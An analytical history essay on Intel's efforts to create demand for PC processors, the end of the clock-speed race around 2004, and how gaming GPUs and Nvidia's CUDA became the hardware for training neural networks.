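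The two jobs often conflicted. When Intel developed software that played DVDs on a PC without extra hardware, Job 1 required giving it to as many firms as possible, while Job 2 required keeping it from competitors and selling it to PC makers. The lab gave its circuit design for the Universal Serial Bus (USB), the standard socket for plugging in printers, cameras and other devices, to both Intel's chip division and that division's rivals. Jim Pappas, who led the USB work, recalled that the division was "livid".

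Gawer and Henderson classed 20 of the 27 projects as connectors, technologies that link the processor to other products. Intel shared its designs cheaply in 18 of these. It also gave software firms early versions of new processors, usually six to twelve months before the processors went on sale. Claude Leglise, who ran relations with developers, would pay half the cost of a risky program but not all of it, because a firm with none of its own money in the program would have little reason to sell it.

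The study explains Intel's reasoning well, but it did not include interviews with the outside firms, so it cannot establish whether they believed Intel's promises. The lab's restraint also did not extend to everything Intel tried. Intel lost $750 million on ProShare, its videoconferencing product. Dave Johnson, an engineering manager at the lab, said Intel had been so keen to sell processors that it pushed prices down until neither it nor its competitors could make money. Some of the smaller competitors left the market.

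### Native signal processing

In late 1994 Grove announced a more direct way to use up processing power. PCs that handled sound, video or telephone calls often needed a separate chip, a digital signal processor, to do the arithmetic. Intel's native signal processing (NSP) software would let the main processor do it instead. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that Intel saw NSP as an ideal way to "eat up the MIPS" on people's desks. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, measures processing speed. The software needed at least a 75-megahertz Pentium, and realistically one of 100 megahertz or more.

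The engineer Phil Lapsley examined the idea in *NSP Shows Promise* in May 1995. Signal processing consists largely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. A 100-megahertz Pentium needed three cycles for each multiply-and-add, so it could do about 33 million a second, as many as the fastest programmable signal processors. A separate signal processor and its supporting parts cost about $50, enough to matter in a cheap PC.

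Synthesizing music with eight voices at 22,000 samples a second took 7 per cent of the Pentium's time. Most music hardware already produced 32 voices at twice that rate. That was eight times as much work and would have taken 56 per cent of the processor's time, so anyone who wanted good sound and a responsive PC would have had a reason to buy a faster one.

Sound and video also have to be processed on time, or they stutter. Windows 3.1, Microsoft's operating system at the time, could not reliably interrupt one program to run a more urgent one. Intel's software therefore included a small operating system that could interrupt Windows. The software also gave programmers functions they could use without going through Windows, and Intel was developing versions for other operating systems. Programs that used these functions would have been easier to move from Windows to another system.

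In July 1995 Microsoft's chief executive, Bill Gates, tried to persuade Grove not to release NSP. According to a history of Intel quoted by Gawer and Henderson, Microsoft warned PC makers that future versions of Windows would not support NSP. Intel could not reach customers without those PC makers, and by the end of July it had agreed to stop promoting the software. In August Gates told Grove that Microsoft might not support Intel's next processors if Intel kept developing software that competed with Windows.

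In its later antitrust case, the US Justice Department called this predatory conduct meant to protect Microsoft's operating-system monopoly. Microsoft also had practical objections. Intel had written the first version for Windows 3.1 just as Microsoft was about to release Windows 95, and customers were likely to blame Microsoft if poorly tested software caused faults. These concerns were genuine, but they would not by themselves explain a threat to withhold support from Intel's processors.

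It is hard to know how NSP would have done without Microsoft's opposition. Lapsley found that no software company had yet announced a program for it, and it did not support most PC games, which ran under the older operating system DOS. But the technical idea was sound. At a trade show in November 1996, Grove demonstrated a PC playing a DVD with software alone (Grove, *Comdex Fall 1996*). Microsoft later built parts of NSP into Windows, but by the end of 1998 it still had not provided some of the main features Intel had been ready to offer in 1995.

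Intel had got round the waiting problem by building the software itself, only for the owner of another necessary complement to stop it.

### An insider's criticism of the venture arm

Intel also bought stakes in young companies that might increase demand for PCs. By early 1997 it had shares in more than 50, worth over half a billion dollars, including a maker of 3-D worlds for the internet and a firm that combined online shopping, chat and storytelling. Avram Miller and Leslie Vadasz founded the investment group in 1991 to inform Intel's long-term strategy, help its existing business and earn an adequate return. Miller gives the group a mixed verdict in *Intel Capital*, an essay named after it.

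The group earned billions, and Miller wrote in *Why Did Intel Capital Fail to Influence Intel's Strategy* (2025) that it was once the second-largest contributor to Intel's earnings. It also helped the PC business, above all by promoting fast internet connections for homes. In 1992, Intel began working on cable modems with General Instrument, which supplied cable television companies. But Miller thinks the group failed at the first aim, which he considered the most important. He could not persuade Grove that the internet was more than a way of connecting PCs.

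Miller's memoir gives examples of ventures he called "zero-billion-dollar businesses". In 1988 he wanted Intel to buy Cisco, a small maker of networking equipment, for what he thought would be less than $100 million. Grove found that too expensive, and in the mid-1990s he turned Cisco down again at $4 billion. Intel's own networking division eventually sold more than $1 billion of products a year, but Grove asked its head why Intel should invest in it when processors earned $1 billion in profit every quarter.

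Miller was arguing for his own proposals, and he chose his examples with decades of hindsight. He concedes that Cisco would probably never have flourished inside Intel. Intel's later attempts to diversify went badly. Between 1999 and 2001 it entered five new markets, including toys, web hosting and music players, and it had left all of them by mid-2002. It paid $1.25 billion for Giga, which made optical communications chips, and in 2007 it sold its optical communications business for $85 million.

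A reader of Miller's blog who seems to know Intel well offered a more general explanation. Intel's finance and manufacturing staff compared what each product earned from a given amount of silicon, and almost nothing compared well with a PC processor. By that standard, the reader wrote, making graphics chips meant "giving away" silicon. This reasoning is sensible when a company's factories are full, but it can also lead the company to reject new uses while they are still small.

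Intel has not settled what the group is for. It announced in January 2025 that it would spin the group off, but its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, cancelled the plan in April. Global Corporate Venturing's *Intel's Lip-Bu Tan start-up investment critical business* quotes him calling corporate venture investment "the eyes and ears for me", which is close to Miller's first aim.

### What people did with the processors

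In 1996 Grove told the PC industry that it was in a "war for eyeballs" with television. The world had about three times as many televisions as PCs. He wanted people to use PCs for entertainment and for staying in touch, and he was more accurate about these uses than about when they would catch on.

| Use that Intel promoted in the 1990s | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video calls | ProShare failed; free internet calling made video calls common in the mid-2000s |
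| Watching television on a PC | Online video became popular after 2005, then spread to phones and back to televisions |
| Storing and editing photographs | Became common around 2000, as digital cameras got cheaper |
| Complex games over the internet | Grew quickly from the late 1990s |
| Running household appliances | Remained a minor use of PCs; phones and smart speakers later took it on |

The list leaves out the World Wide Web, which brought many households to the PC. Tim Berners-Lee invented it around 1990 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to help researchers share documents. In 1993 programmers at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that made the web easy for other people to use. Neither CERN nor the university was trying to sell processors. Intel began promoting internet video and telephone calls only once the web was spreading.

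The web also needed less processing power than Intel might have wished. A 1990s web page was mostly text and still pictures, and it usually took longer to download over a telephone line than to process. The web brought Intel new users, who had more reason to want faster chips when they turned to games and media. *Quake*, a 1996 game from the small Texan studio id Software, drew its 3-D scenes with arithmetic that the Pentium did much faster than earlier Intel chips. Playing compressed music files took up a large share of an early Pentium's processing time.

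Even so, processors could account for only a small part of Moore's 10^16 transistors. If all 60 million processors that Intel sold in 1996 had been its most complex model, with 5.5 million transistors each, they would have contained about 3.3 × 10^14, or 3 per cent of the total. Memory used far more. A PC with 16 megabytes of memory had about 134 million transistors for storing data, one for each bit, so every program that needed more memory added to the demand for transistors.

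Intel was better at improving the PC in general than at choosing what people would do with it. PCI, USB and cable modems were useful whatever people wanted from their computers, whereas ProShare depended on their wanting videoconferencing. This comparison slightly favors the first three, since almost any successful use of the PC would have made them look like good investments.

No one can separate the effect of Intel's spending from that of the web, either. Intel's sales rose from $1.9 billion in 1987 to $26.3 billion in 1998, and its profit rose from $0.24 billion to $6.1 billion. Michael Slater, who published a newsletter on processors, told Kirkpatrick that the PC had been very weak compared with Apple's Macintosh in 1991, and that the gap had since narrowed "very much because of Intel's attention". Much of the demand would probably have come anyway, but Intel kept an unusually large share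 of the gains. In 1996 it earned more than the ten largest PC makers combined.

### When the gains appeared in the economy

Businesses had been buying computers for decades by then, with little visible effect on productivity, or output per hour of work. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". When productivity growth did pick up, it surprised nearly everyone. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) compares what forecasters knew at each date with the figures that statisticians later settled on. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity in American business outside farming to grow by about 1.2 per cent a year over the next decade, and four years later it expected 2.7 per cent.

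The first official estimate of growth in 1996, published early in 1997, was 0.8 per cent. Years of revisions raised it to 2.7 per cent. Anyone judging the value of computers by the latest statistics in early 1997 would have missed an acceleration that had already begun.

Productivity growth rose from about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7 per cent in the second. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of this increase to information technology. Businesses' growing use of computers, software and communications equipment accounted for almost half a percentage point, and faster improvement in making computers and their chips accounted for about a quarter of a point.

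Economists calculate how much computers add to growth by multiplying the growth of the stock of computers by the share of business income that computers earn. In the early 1990s the stock of hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year and earned about 1.4 per cent of income, so it added only 0.24 of a percentage point to growth (17 × 0.014). This explains much of Solow's puzzle, since computers were still too small a part of the economy to have much effect. By the late 1990s hardware was adding about 0.6 of a point.

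But nobody observes the income that computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers gave businesses the same net return as other assets, about 4 per cent in 1997. A PC also lost about 30 per cent of its value that year through depreciation and another 34 per cent because computer prices were falling, so it had to earn 68 cents for each dollar of its value. If businesses bought PCs that didn't earn this much, the calculation overstates how much computers contributed to growth. Federal Reserve economists who made different assumptions estimated that computers contributed anywhere from less than zero to more than 0.8 of a percentage point to growth in the late 1990s.

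The quarter-point from production is also weaker evidence about uses than it may seem. It comes from chip and computer makers producing much more computing power with the same labour and equipment. Customers paid for that power, but the figure doesn't show what they achieved with it. The best evidence that they achieved something is the acceleration in total output per hour, which statisticians measure without assuming anything about the return on computers.

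The productivity boom did not last. Jorgenson and colleagues found that information technology contributed less to productivity growth after the technology crash of 2000, though productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. In 2007 they forecast that it would grow by an average of around 2.5 per cent a year over the next decade. From 2005 to 2015 it grew by roughly 1.4 per cent a year, close to the rate before the boom.

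## The clock-speed race and why it stopped

Around the time the productivity boom ended, Intel's processors stopped improving in the way the company had planned. In his November 1996 speech about the war for eyeballs, Grove also forecast that a microprocessor in 2011 might have 1 billion transistors and a clock speed of 10 gigahertz (GHz), or 10 billion cycles per second.

| | Intel's processor in 1996 | Grove's forecast for 2011 | Intel's Core i7-2600K, 2011 |
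|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 5.5 million | 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| Clock speed | 0.2 GHz | 10 GHz | 3.4 GHz |
| Millions of instructions per second (MIPS) | 400 | 100,000 | Over 100,000, with all four cores working |

The Core i7-2600K was a desktop chip for ordinary buyers. Intel's most expensive desktop processor of 2011, the Core i7-3960X, had about 2.3 billion transistors and ran at 3.3 GHz. Both could go a little faster in short bursts, but neither reached 4 GHz.

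Grove was right about transistors, roughly right about total processing power, and wrong by a factor of three about clock speed. But the 2011 figure for processing power comes from a simple test that can be divided evenly among the chip's four cores, each of which is a complete processor, and many real programs can't be divided that way. Clock speeds did not reach the forecast in later years either. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in bursts.

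For the first eight years the forecast looked too low. To get from 0.2 GHz to 10 GHz in 15 years, clock speed had to double about every 2.7 years, which would have put it at 1.6 GHz in late 2004. By then Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor.

### Cycles and work per cycle

In each clock cycle, a processor's circuits complete one small step of work. The speed of a program therefore depends on two numbers:

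instructions per second = cycles per second × instructions per cycle

The 1996 processor ran at 200 million cycles a second and completed about two instructions per cycle, which gives the 400 MIPS in the table.

Intel's designers had worked on both numbers. They gave the Pentium a second path for instructions, so it could handle two at once. The next processor, the Pentium Pro, had three paths and could run instructions out of order when an earlier one was stuck. But an instruction often needs the result of the one before it, so extra paths are idle much of the time. Doubling the transistors in a processor made it only about 50 per cent faster, according to *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council.

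Raising the clock speed was easier. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. If engineers divide the pipeline into more, shorter stages, each stage takes less time and the clock can run faster. A clock cycle took the time of 60 to 90 of a chip's basic switching operations in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–04. Shorter stages made clocks about four times as fast, on top of the gain from faster transistors.

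The Pentium 4, which Intel launched in November 2000, took this approach much further. Its pipeline had 20 stages, twice as many as the Pentium III's, and a 2004 version code-named Prescott had 31. A processor with a long pipeline must start new instructions well before it has finished the old ones. This causes trouble at branches, which are common in programs, because the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The processor guesses which way the program will go, and if it guesses wrong, it has to throw away the instructions in the pipeline and start again.

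As an invented example, suppose a processor normally completes two instructions per cycle, guesses wrong once in every 100 instructions, and loses one cycle per pipeline stage for each wrong guess. With 10 stages, 100 instructions take 60 cycles (50 + 10). With 20 stages they take 70, and with 31 they take 81. The 31-stage processor therefore needs a clock 35 per cent faster to match the 10-stage one. Memory makes this worse because it does not speed up with the processor. A wait of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) lasts 100 cycles at 1 GHz and 300 cycles at 3 GHz.

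The first Pentium 4s ran at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz, but on many existing programs they were no faster than a Pentium III at about 1 GHz. The 1.7 GHz model, released in April 2001, was the first to be clearly faster.

### The number that sold processors

The long pipeline made commercial sense because buyers could easily compare clock speeds but could not see how much work a chip did per cycle, which varies from program to program and is hard to advertise. *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003), a Wall Street Journal article, explains that many things affect a computer's performance, but Intel promoted clock speed. Intel was also the first chip maker to advertise directly to the public, with its "Intel Inside" campaign.

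Intel's main rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), could also compete on clock speed. By early 2000 both companies were close to 1 GHz. Amid rumours that AMD would reach it at the end of March, Intel brought its announcement forward by several months, to 8 March. AMD announced on 6 March and won by two days (Diefendorff, 2000, *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*). AMD's shares rose 14 per cent that day, according to CNNfn's *AMD leads Intel in chip race* (2000), and its chairman said 1 GHz had long been a "paramount goal" for the industry.

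Customers gained less. Intel (2000) advertised a 15 per cent improvement over the fastest processors then on sale. Tom's Hardware's *The Giga Battle* (2000) saw "no urgent need" for a 1 GHz chip, since software already ran very quickly at 800 MHz, and criticised Intel for skipping the speeds in between.

The hurry also led to mistakes. In the summer of 2000 Intel launched a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, then recalled it within a month because it was unreliable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had been rushing out products to keep up with AMD, and that analysts thought it was now testing more slowly to avoid further embarrassment.

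After Intel released the Pentium 4, AMD could no longer match Intel's clock speeds, although AMD's chips did more in each cycle. AMD campaigned against what it called the megahertz myth, but in 2001 it also began giving its processors names that looked like clock speeds. The Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz, but its name suggested a comparison with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4.

### Why smaller transistors stayed cool, and then didn't

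A transistor uses power mainly when it switches. Switching power is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is capacitance (the charge the circuit must move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers raise only f, the chip's heat output from switching rises in proportion.

Shrinking the transistors got round this. Moore pointed out in 1965 that a chip with smaller dimensions can run faster for the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the detailed rules, now called Dennard scaling. Cutting every length and voltage to 0.7 of its previous value lets the transistors switch fast enough to raise the frequency by a factor of 1.43.

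| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared, V² | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency, f | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor (C·V²·f) | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| **Power per unit of area** | **1.00** | **2.04** |

If the voltage falls from one generation to the next, a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them 43 per cent faster without producing more heat. It then does nearly three times the processing for the same electricity. If the voltage stays fixed, the heat doubles with each generation and is more than eight times as great after three.

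Chips had been getting hotter even while voltages were falling, because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed. The National Research Council cites a comparison of the Pentium 4 with Intel's 486, released in 1989, adjusted as if Intel had made both with the same technology. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast but used 23 times as much power. By the early 2000s the fastest processors were approaching 130 watts, about the most heat that fans and metal fins could remove.

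Then leakage stopped the voltage from falling much further. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Engineers had to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage, or the transistor would have switched too slowly. The threshold acts as an energy barrier, and at normal temperatures a few electrons have enough energy to cross it even when the transistor is off. This leakage current grows about tenfold for each tenth of a volt the threshold drops.

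Threshold voltages were once about 0.8 volts, and the leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 volts would make the leakage 100,000 times as large in each of a chip's roughly 100 million transistors. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which Intel introduced around the start of 2004, leakage was adding noticeably to total power, and engineers could lower voltages only slowly from then on.

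Grove had based his forecast partly on "the laws of physics". Dennard had already described this physics in his 1974 paper, warning that the current through a switched-off transistor would not shrink with everything else. For most of the next thirty years, this current was so small that designers could ignore it.

### The end of the race in 2004

Prescott, the first 90-nanometre Pentium 4, went on sale in February 2004. Clark had written less than three months earlier that the new manufacturing technology would produce chips that were faster and cheaper and used less power. Prescott used up to 115 watts, and Intel never sold one that ran faster than 3.8 GHz. Intel was already developing a successor, Tejas, with a pipeline of 40 to 50 stages.

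*Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004) reported on 7 May that Intel was cancelling Tejas and a related server chip, Jayhawk, and would concentrate on dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. An Intel spokesman, Bill Kircos, told IT World Canada that the company had found it could finish the dual-core chips sooner, and that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had nothing to do with the decision. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead linked the decision to continued trouble with high-frequency chips and their power use at 90 nanometres. It also reported that Intel was bringing its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months.

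Paul Otellini, Intel's president, soon came close to confirming the second explanation. In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, he attributed the company's "hard right-hand turn" to heat and said Intel would otherwise have "run into a power wall". "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he added. He still maintained that the 90-nanometre technology had no power problem. A critic replied in Internet News' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* that it was "a form of problem" if Intel had to change its plans because faster chips used too much power.

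Intel had also promised a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for late 2004, but it postponed the chip and then abandoned it. CRN's *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors* quotes Keith Josephson, whose company built and sold computers. He worried about how to explain the new approach to customers, who had compared processors almost entirely by "megahertz and cache size" (a cache is a small, fast memory on the chip).

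Intel's long-term replacement for the Pentium 4 came from engineers in Haifa, Israel, who had been working on a laptop processor since 2001. According to Clark, they designed this chip, the Pentium M, under a limit on clock speed and rejected features that would have made it faster but drained the battery. Mooly Eden, one of the managers, remembered "very long and very emotional arguments" in which colleagues accused him of stopping innovation.

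A 1.7 GHz Pentium M was about as fast as an earlier laptop chip at 2.4 GHz, so it did roughly 40 per cent more work per cycle. It used less than a third of the power, and Intel could charge $182 more for it. Buyers would evidently pay for something other than clock speed, though this followed a $300 million advertising campaign about wireless laptops. The Core 2 desktop processors of 2006, which descended from the Pentium M, ran at less than 3 GHz and easily outperformed the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4.

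### More cores, more work for programmers

Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. In Intel's designs, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. A core with two-thirds of the performance therefore uses about half the power, and a pair of them can do a third more work than the original. The pair needs more transistors, but transistors were still getting cheaper.

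To get that extra third, however, somebody has to divide the work between the cores, because a program that does one thing after another uses only one of them. Programmers had rarely needed to divide work this way. Their software ran faster on each new processor without any changes, and they used much of the extra speed to add features. Microsoft's Windows NT had 4 to 5 million lines of code in 1993, and its successor for servers had about 50 million in 2003.

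Searching a photograph for an object shows why dividing work among cores is difficult. A programmer can give each of four cores a quarter of the picture. If the object lies across a boundary, the cores have to exchange information, and moving data takes time and energy. If two cores try to update the same list of results at once, one can overwrite the other's entry, so they have to take turns. If one quarter is more complicated than the rest, three cores finish early and wait for the fourth.

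Some work can't be divided at all. If a share p of a program's running time can be spread evenly over N cores, the program runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. When p is 75 per cent, four cores make the program 2.3 times as fast and sixteen make it 3.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 4 times as fast, because the undivided quarter takes as long as ever.

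The change therefore affected some users much more than others. A website's computers answer thousands of separate requests and can easily spread them over many cores, but a word processor mostly responds to one person typing. The National Research Council found in 2011 that programmers had learned to use two or even four cores by running a separate task on each, but few had managed to split a single task across cores. It estimated that the performance of a single processor had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow only about twofold per decade afterwards. These figures use clock speed as the measure of performance, so they leave out any gains in work per cycle.

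### How much the race wasted

After clock speeds stalled, the chip industry kept producing useful capacity because designers could use better transistors in other ways. Some people conclude that the race wasted very little, since factories are the expensive part of the business and can make whatever design a company gives them.

Intel's experience with its factories supports this. According to Clark, the huge plants Intel was building in Oregon, New Mexico and Ireland had looked like "costly mistakes" in 2002, but a year later they were nearly ready and PC sales were recovering. One of these $3 billion plants could produce as much as three older-style plants costing $6 billion in total. Their technology could also be used to make chips other than the Pentium 4. In May 2004, within days of cancelling Tejas, Intel launched a 90-nanometre Pentium M with slightly more transistors than Prescott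 and a power rating of about 21 watts.

Intel also invested in research and development, spending about $4.8 billion on it in 2004, compared with $3.8 billion on plants and equipment. Much of the research, especially on manufacturing, was still useful after Intel stopped chasing clock speed, and the Tejas engineers took their skills to the dual-core projects. But the Tejas design itself had little value. Intel could not drop the Pentium 4's architecture at once. One person familiar with its plans told IT World Canada that the first dual-core chip for one line of servers would keep the architecture because Intel had too much invested in it. Meanwhile, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun were planning servers that used AMD's Opteron processor.

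The race also held back the alternative of putting several processors on one chip. Some researchers had argued for this since the mid-1990s, but few people paid attention while single processors were getting more than 50 per cent faster every year. The National Research Council judged in 2011 that research on programming such chips was already a decade behind what the industry needed. Programmers had good reason to wait, though. Anyone who divided a program among several processors in 1996 was competing with ordinary programs that doubled in speed about every 20 months without any effort from the programmers who wrote them. After 2004 those programmers had to divide their programs too or accept much slower improvement.

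Intel's recovery depended partly on luck. It had a good design to fall back on in 2004 because its team in Haifa had spent three years trying to make laptop batteries last longer.

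## Graphics chips: built for games, used for AI

Drawing a 3-D scene, unlike running most programs, is easy to divide among a processor's cores. Every point on the screen needs a colour, and the computer can usually work out one point's colour without knowing its neighbours'. Since the 1990s, chip makers have used this fact to build graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Sales to video game players paid for their development. In the 2010s GPUs became the standard chips for training AI, and by late 2026 data centres accounted for nearly all the sales of Nvidia, the GPU maker that gained most from the change.

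### Why games and neural networks need the same arithmetic

An ordinary processor, or central processing unit (CPU), uses much of its silicon to run one list of instructions quickly. This silicon includes large caches and circuits that guess which instructions come next and reorder instructions. A GPU's designers leave out most of this to fit more circuits for arithmetic. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a gaming card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, with a desktop processor. The card had 240 simple cores and the processor had two. The card could keep thousands of tasks in progress, so when one had to wait for memory, the core switched to another.

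A game stores a character or a building as a mesh of triangles. To show the mesh from a new angle, the computer multiplies the coordinates of every corner by a matrix, a small grid of numbers that describes the rotation. In two dimensions, a quarter turn moves the point (3, 2) to (−2, 3):

new x = 0 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = −2

new y = 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3

Each corner takes 16 multiplications in three dimensions with perspective. The computer then does similar sums to work out how much light each surface reflects. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2 million points to colour, and a smooth game redraws them 60 times a second.

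A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a value based on the total. A unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 that receives 3 and 2 gets 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = −0.5, which is the same sort of sum as the rotation. Training, which changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors, also consists mostly of multiplying matrices. A layer of 11,008 units that each receive 4,096 numbers has about 45 million weights, and each weight requires a multiplication for every example. The units in a layer don't depend on one another's results, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once.

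### How gamers paid for the hardware

Scientists had wanted highly parallel computers long before GPUs, but there were too few of them to cover the cost. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985. Its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chips designed specifically for neural networks in the 1990s did not last either, because each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to spread the expense across.

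Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million. An $80 million design adds $8 per card when spread over 10 million gaming cards, but $800,000 per machine when spread over 100 research machines. Gamers bought millions of cards and kept replacing them because each generation rendered better graphics.

Games also pushed the chips towards general use. Early GPUs could do only a fixed set of drawing steps, but game designers wanted to create their own effects. Nvidia therefore let them write short programs, called shaders, to colour each pixel. It then gave the shaders standard 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for much scientific work. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since 1993, recalled in a March 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*) that this was when researchers in other kinds of parallel computing discovered the company's chips.

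The chips were still awkward for them to use. A scientist who wanted to simulate molecules first had to learn how a graphics system worked, according to BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform*. Nvidia removed that obstacle with CUDA, unveiled in 2006 and released in 2007. CUDA combines chip features with software that lets people program the chip for any purpose in a version of C, a common programming language.

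### What CUDA cost Nvidia

Programmers prefer to write for machines that many people already own. Nvidia therefore put CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards, although most gamers had no use for it and would not pay extra. Huang recalled that this raised costs by 50 per cent when Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 35 per cent. He said it consumed all of the company's gross profit, and that Nvidia's market value fell from around $7 billion to $1.5 billion.

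These figures imply a much lower margin than Nvidia reported. A $100 card that costs $65 to make would cost $97.50 after a 50 per cent increase, which leaves a margin of 2.5 per cent. Nvidia's overall margin never fell close to that. It was 29.4 per cent in the quarter to January 2009, during a severe recession, and 44.7 per cent a year later, according to a company statement republished by TechPowerUp. Huang may have been thinking of particular cards.

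His memory of the market value also looks wrong. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to regulators, reports 566.5 million shares in March 2010. A value of $1.5 billion would mean less than $3 a share, and the price never fell that low in those years. The shares fell a long way in 2008, but CUDA was only one possible reason. Nvidia's revenue was a third lower in the second half of that fiscal year than in the first, and the company had set aside nearly $200 million to deal with faulty laptop chips.

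Nvidia did not publish CUDA's cost separately. Its total research and development spending, which also covered chips for games, laptops and phones, rose from $692 million in fiscal 2008 to $909 million in fiscal 2010, about 27 per cent of that year's revenue. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January.) The company lost $68 million in fiscal 2010, then earned $253 million the next year, when it reported a record quarterly gross margin of 48.1 per cent. CUDA was probably a serious expense, but there is no sign in the accounts that it nearly ruined the company.

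At the time, Nvidia's managers treated CUDA as one of several bets. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reports Q4 fiscal'09 financial results* quotes Huang calling the year "extremely difficult" and promising to keep investing. He listed CUDA among the year's advances, along with 3-D glasses, software for simulating physics in games, and mobile chips. Two years later, Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review* gave mobile processors as much prominence as parallel ones. The glasses never became popular, and the first Android tablets, which were supposed to create demand for the mobile chips, sold poorly. Since CUDA was the one bet of several that succeeded enormously, it is misleading to tell the story as a single act of foresight.

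Like Intel in the 1990s, Nvidia worked to create users. By early 2010 more than 300 universities were teaching CUDA. The annual report promotes CUDA for simulating molecules in drug research, where one program ran up to 50 times faster, and for processing seismic data, reconstructing medical images, pricing financial derivatives and converting video. It does not list neural networks, but some of the work was useful for almost any purpose. Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009) report an award to the University of Tennessee for research on linear algebra libraries, which are ready-made programs for tasks such as multiplying matrices.

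### The experiments that found the use

Raina and colleagues at Stanford wanted to train networks with 100 million weights. Recent networks of the same type had 1.6 to 3.8 million, partly because training could take weeks. They noted that power consumption now limited clock speeds, so waiting for a faster CPU would no longer help much.

Moving data was the main obstacle. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent copying numbers between main memory and the card. The team therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches. They then measured how long it took to process a million examples.

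| Weights in the network | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The larger speed-ups came more from the CPU's difficulties with big matrices than from the GPU's efficiency with them, which was the explanation Raina and colleagues gave. Between the second and third rows, the network became about 9 times as large, while the GPU took 7.5 times as long and the CPU 31 times as long. The GPU's advantage was smaller on other tasks, at about 10 times for networks with more local connections and 5 to 15 times for a different learning method. Still, the team could now train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

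In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, persuaded the wider field with their result in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained a network with 60 million weights on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which had gone on sale at about $500 each. Training took five to six days and went through 1.2 million images about 90 times.

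Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of images. A single network, with an error rate of 18.2 per cent, would still have won easily.

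Two cards running for five and a half days do about as much work as one card running for 11 days. If the speed-up was in the range Raina and colleagues had measured for neural networks, a dual-core CPU would have needed between three months and two years. This estimate is rough because both kinds of chip had improved by 2012, but few researchers would have waited that long to test one design.

The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across both cards and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. They expected that faster GPUs and larger sets of images would be enough to improve the results.

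The images were as necessary as the chips. Other researchers had collected them from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Even with faster GPUs, researchers in 1990 would have had no such collection to train a model on.

### Did the hardware choose the idea?

Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Hooker traces backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. In 1989, researchers first combined it with the type of network used for images, but the field did not accept that such networks were promising until the 2010s.

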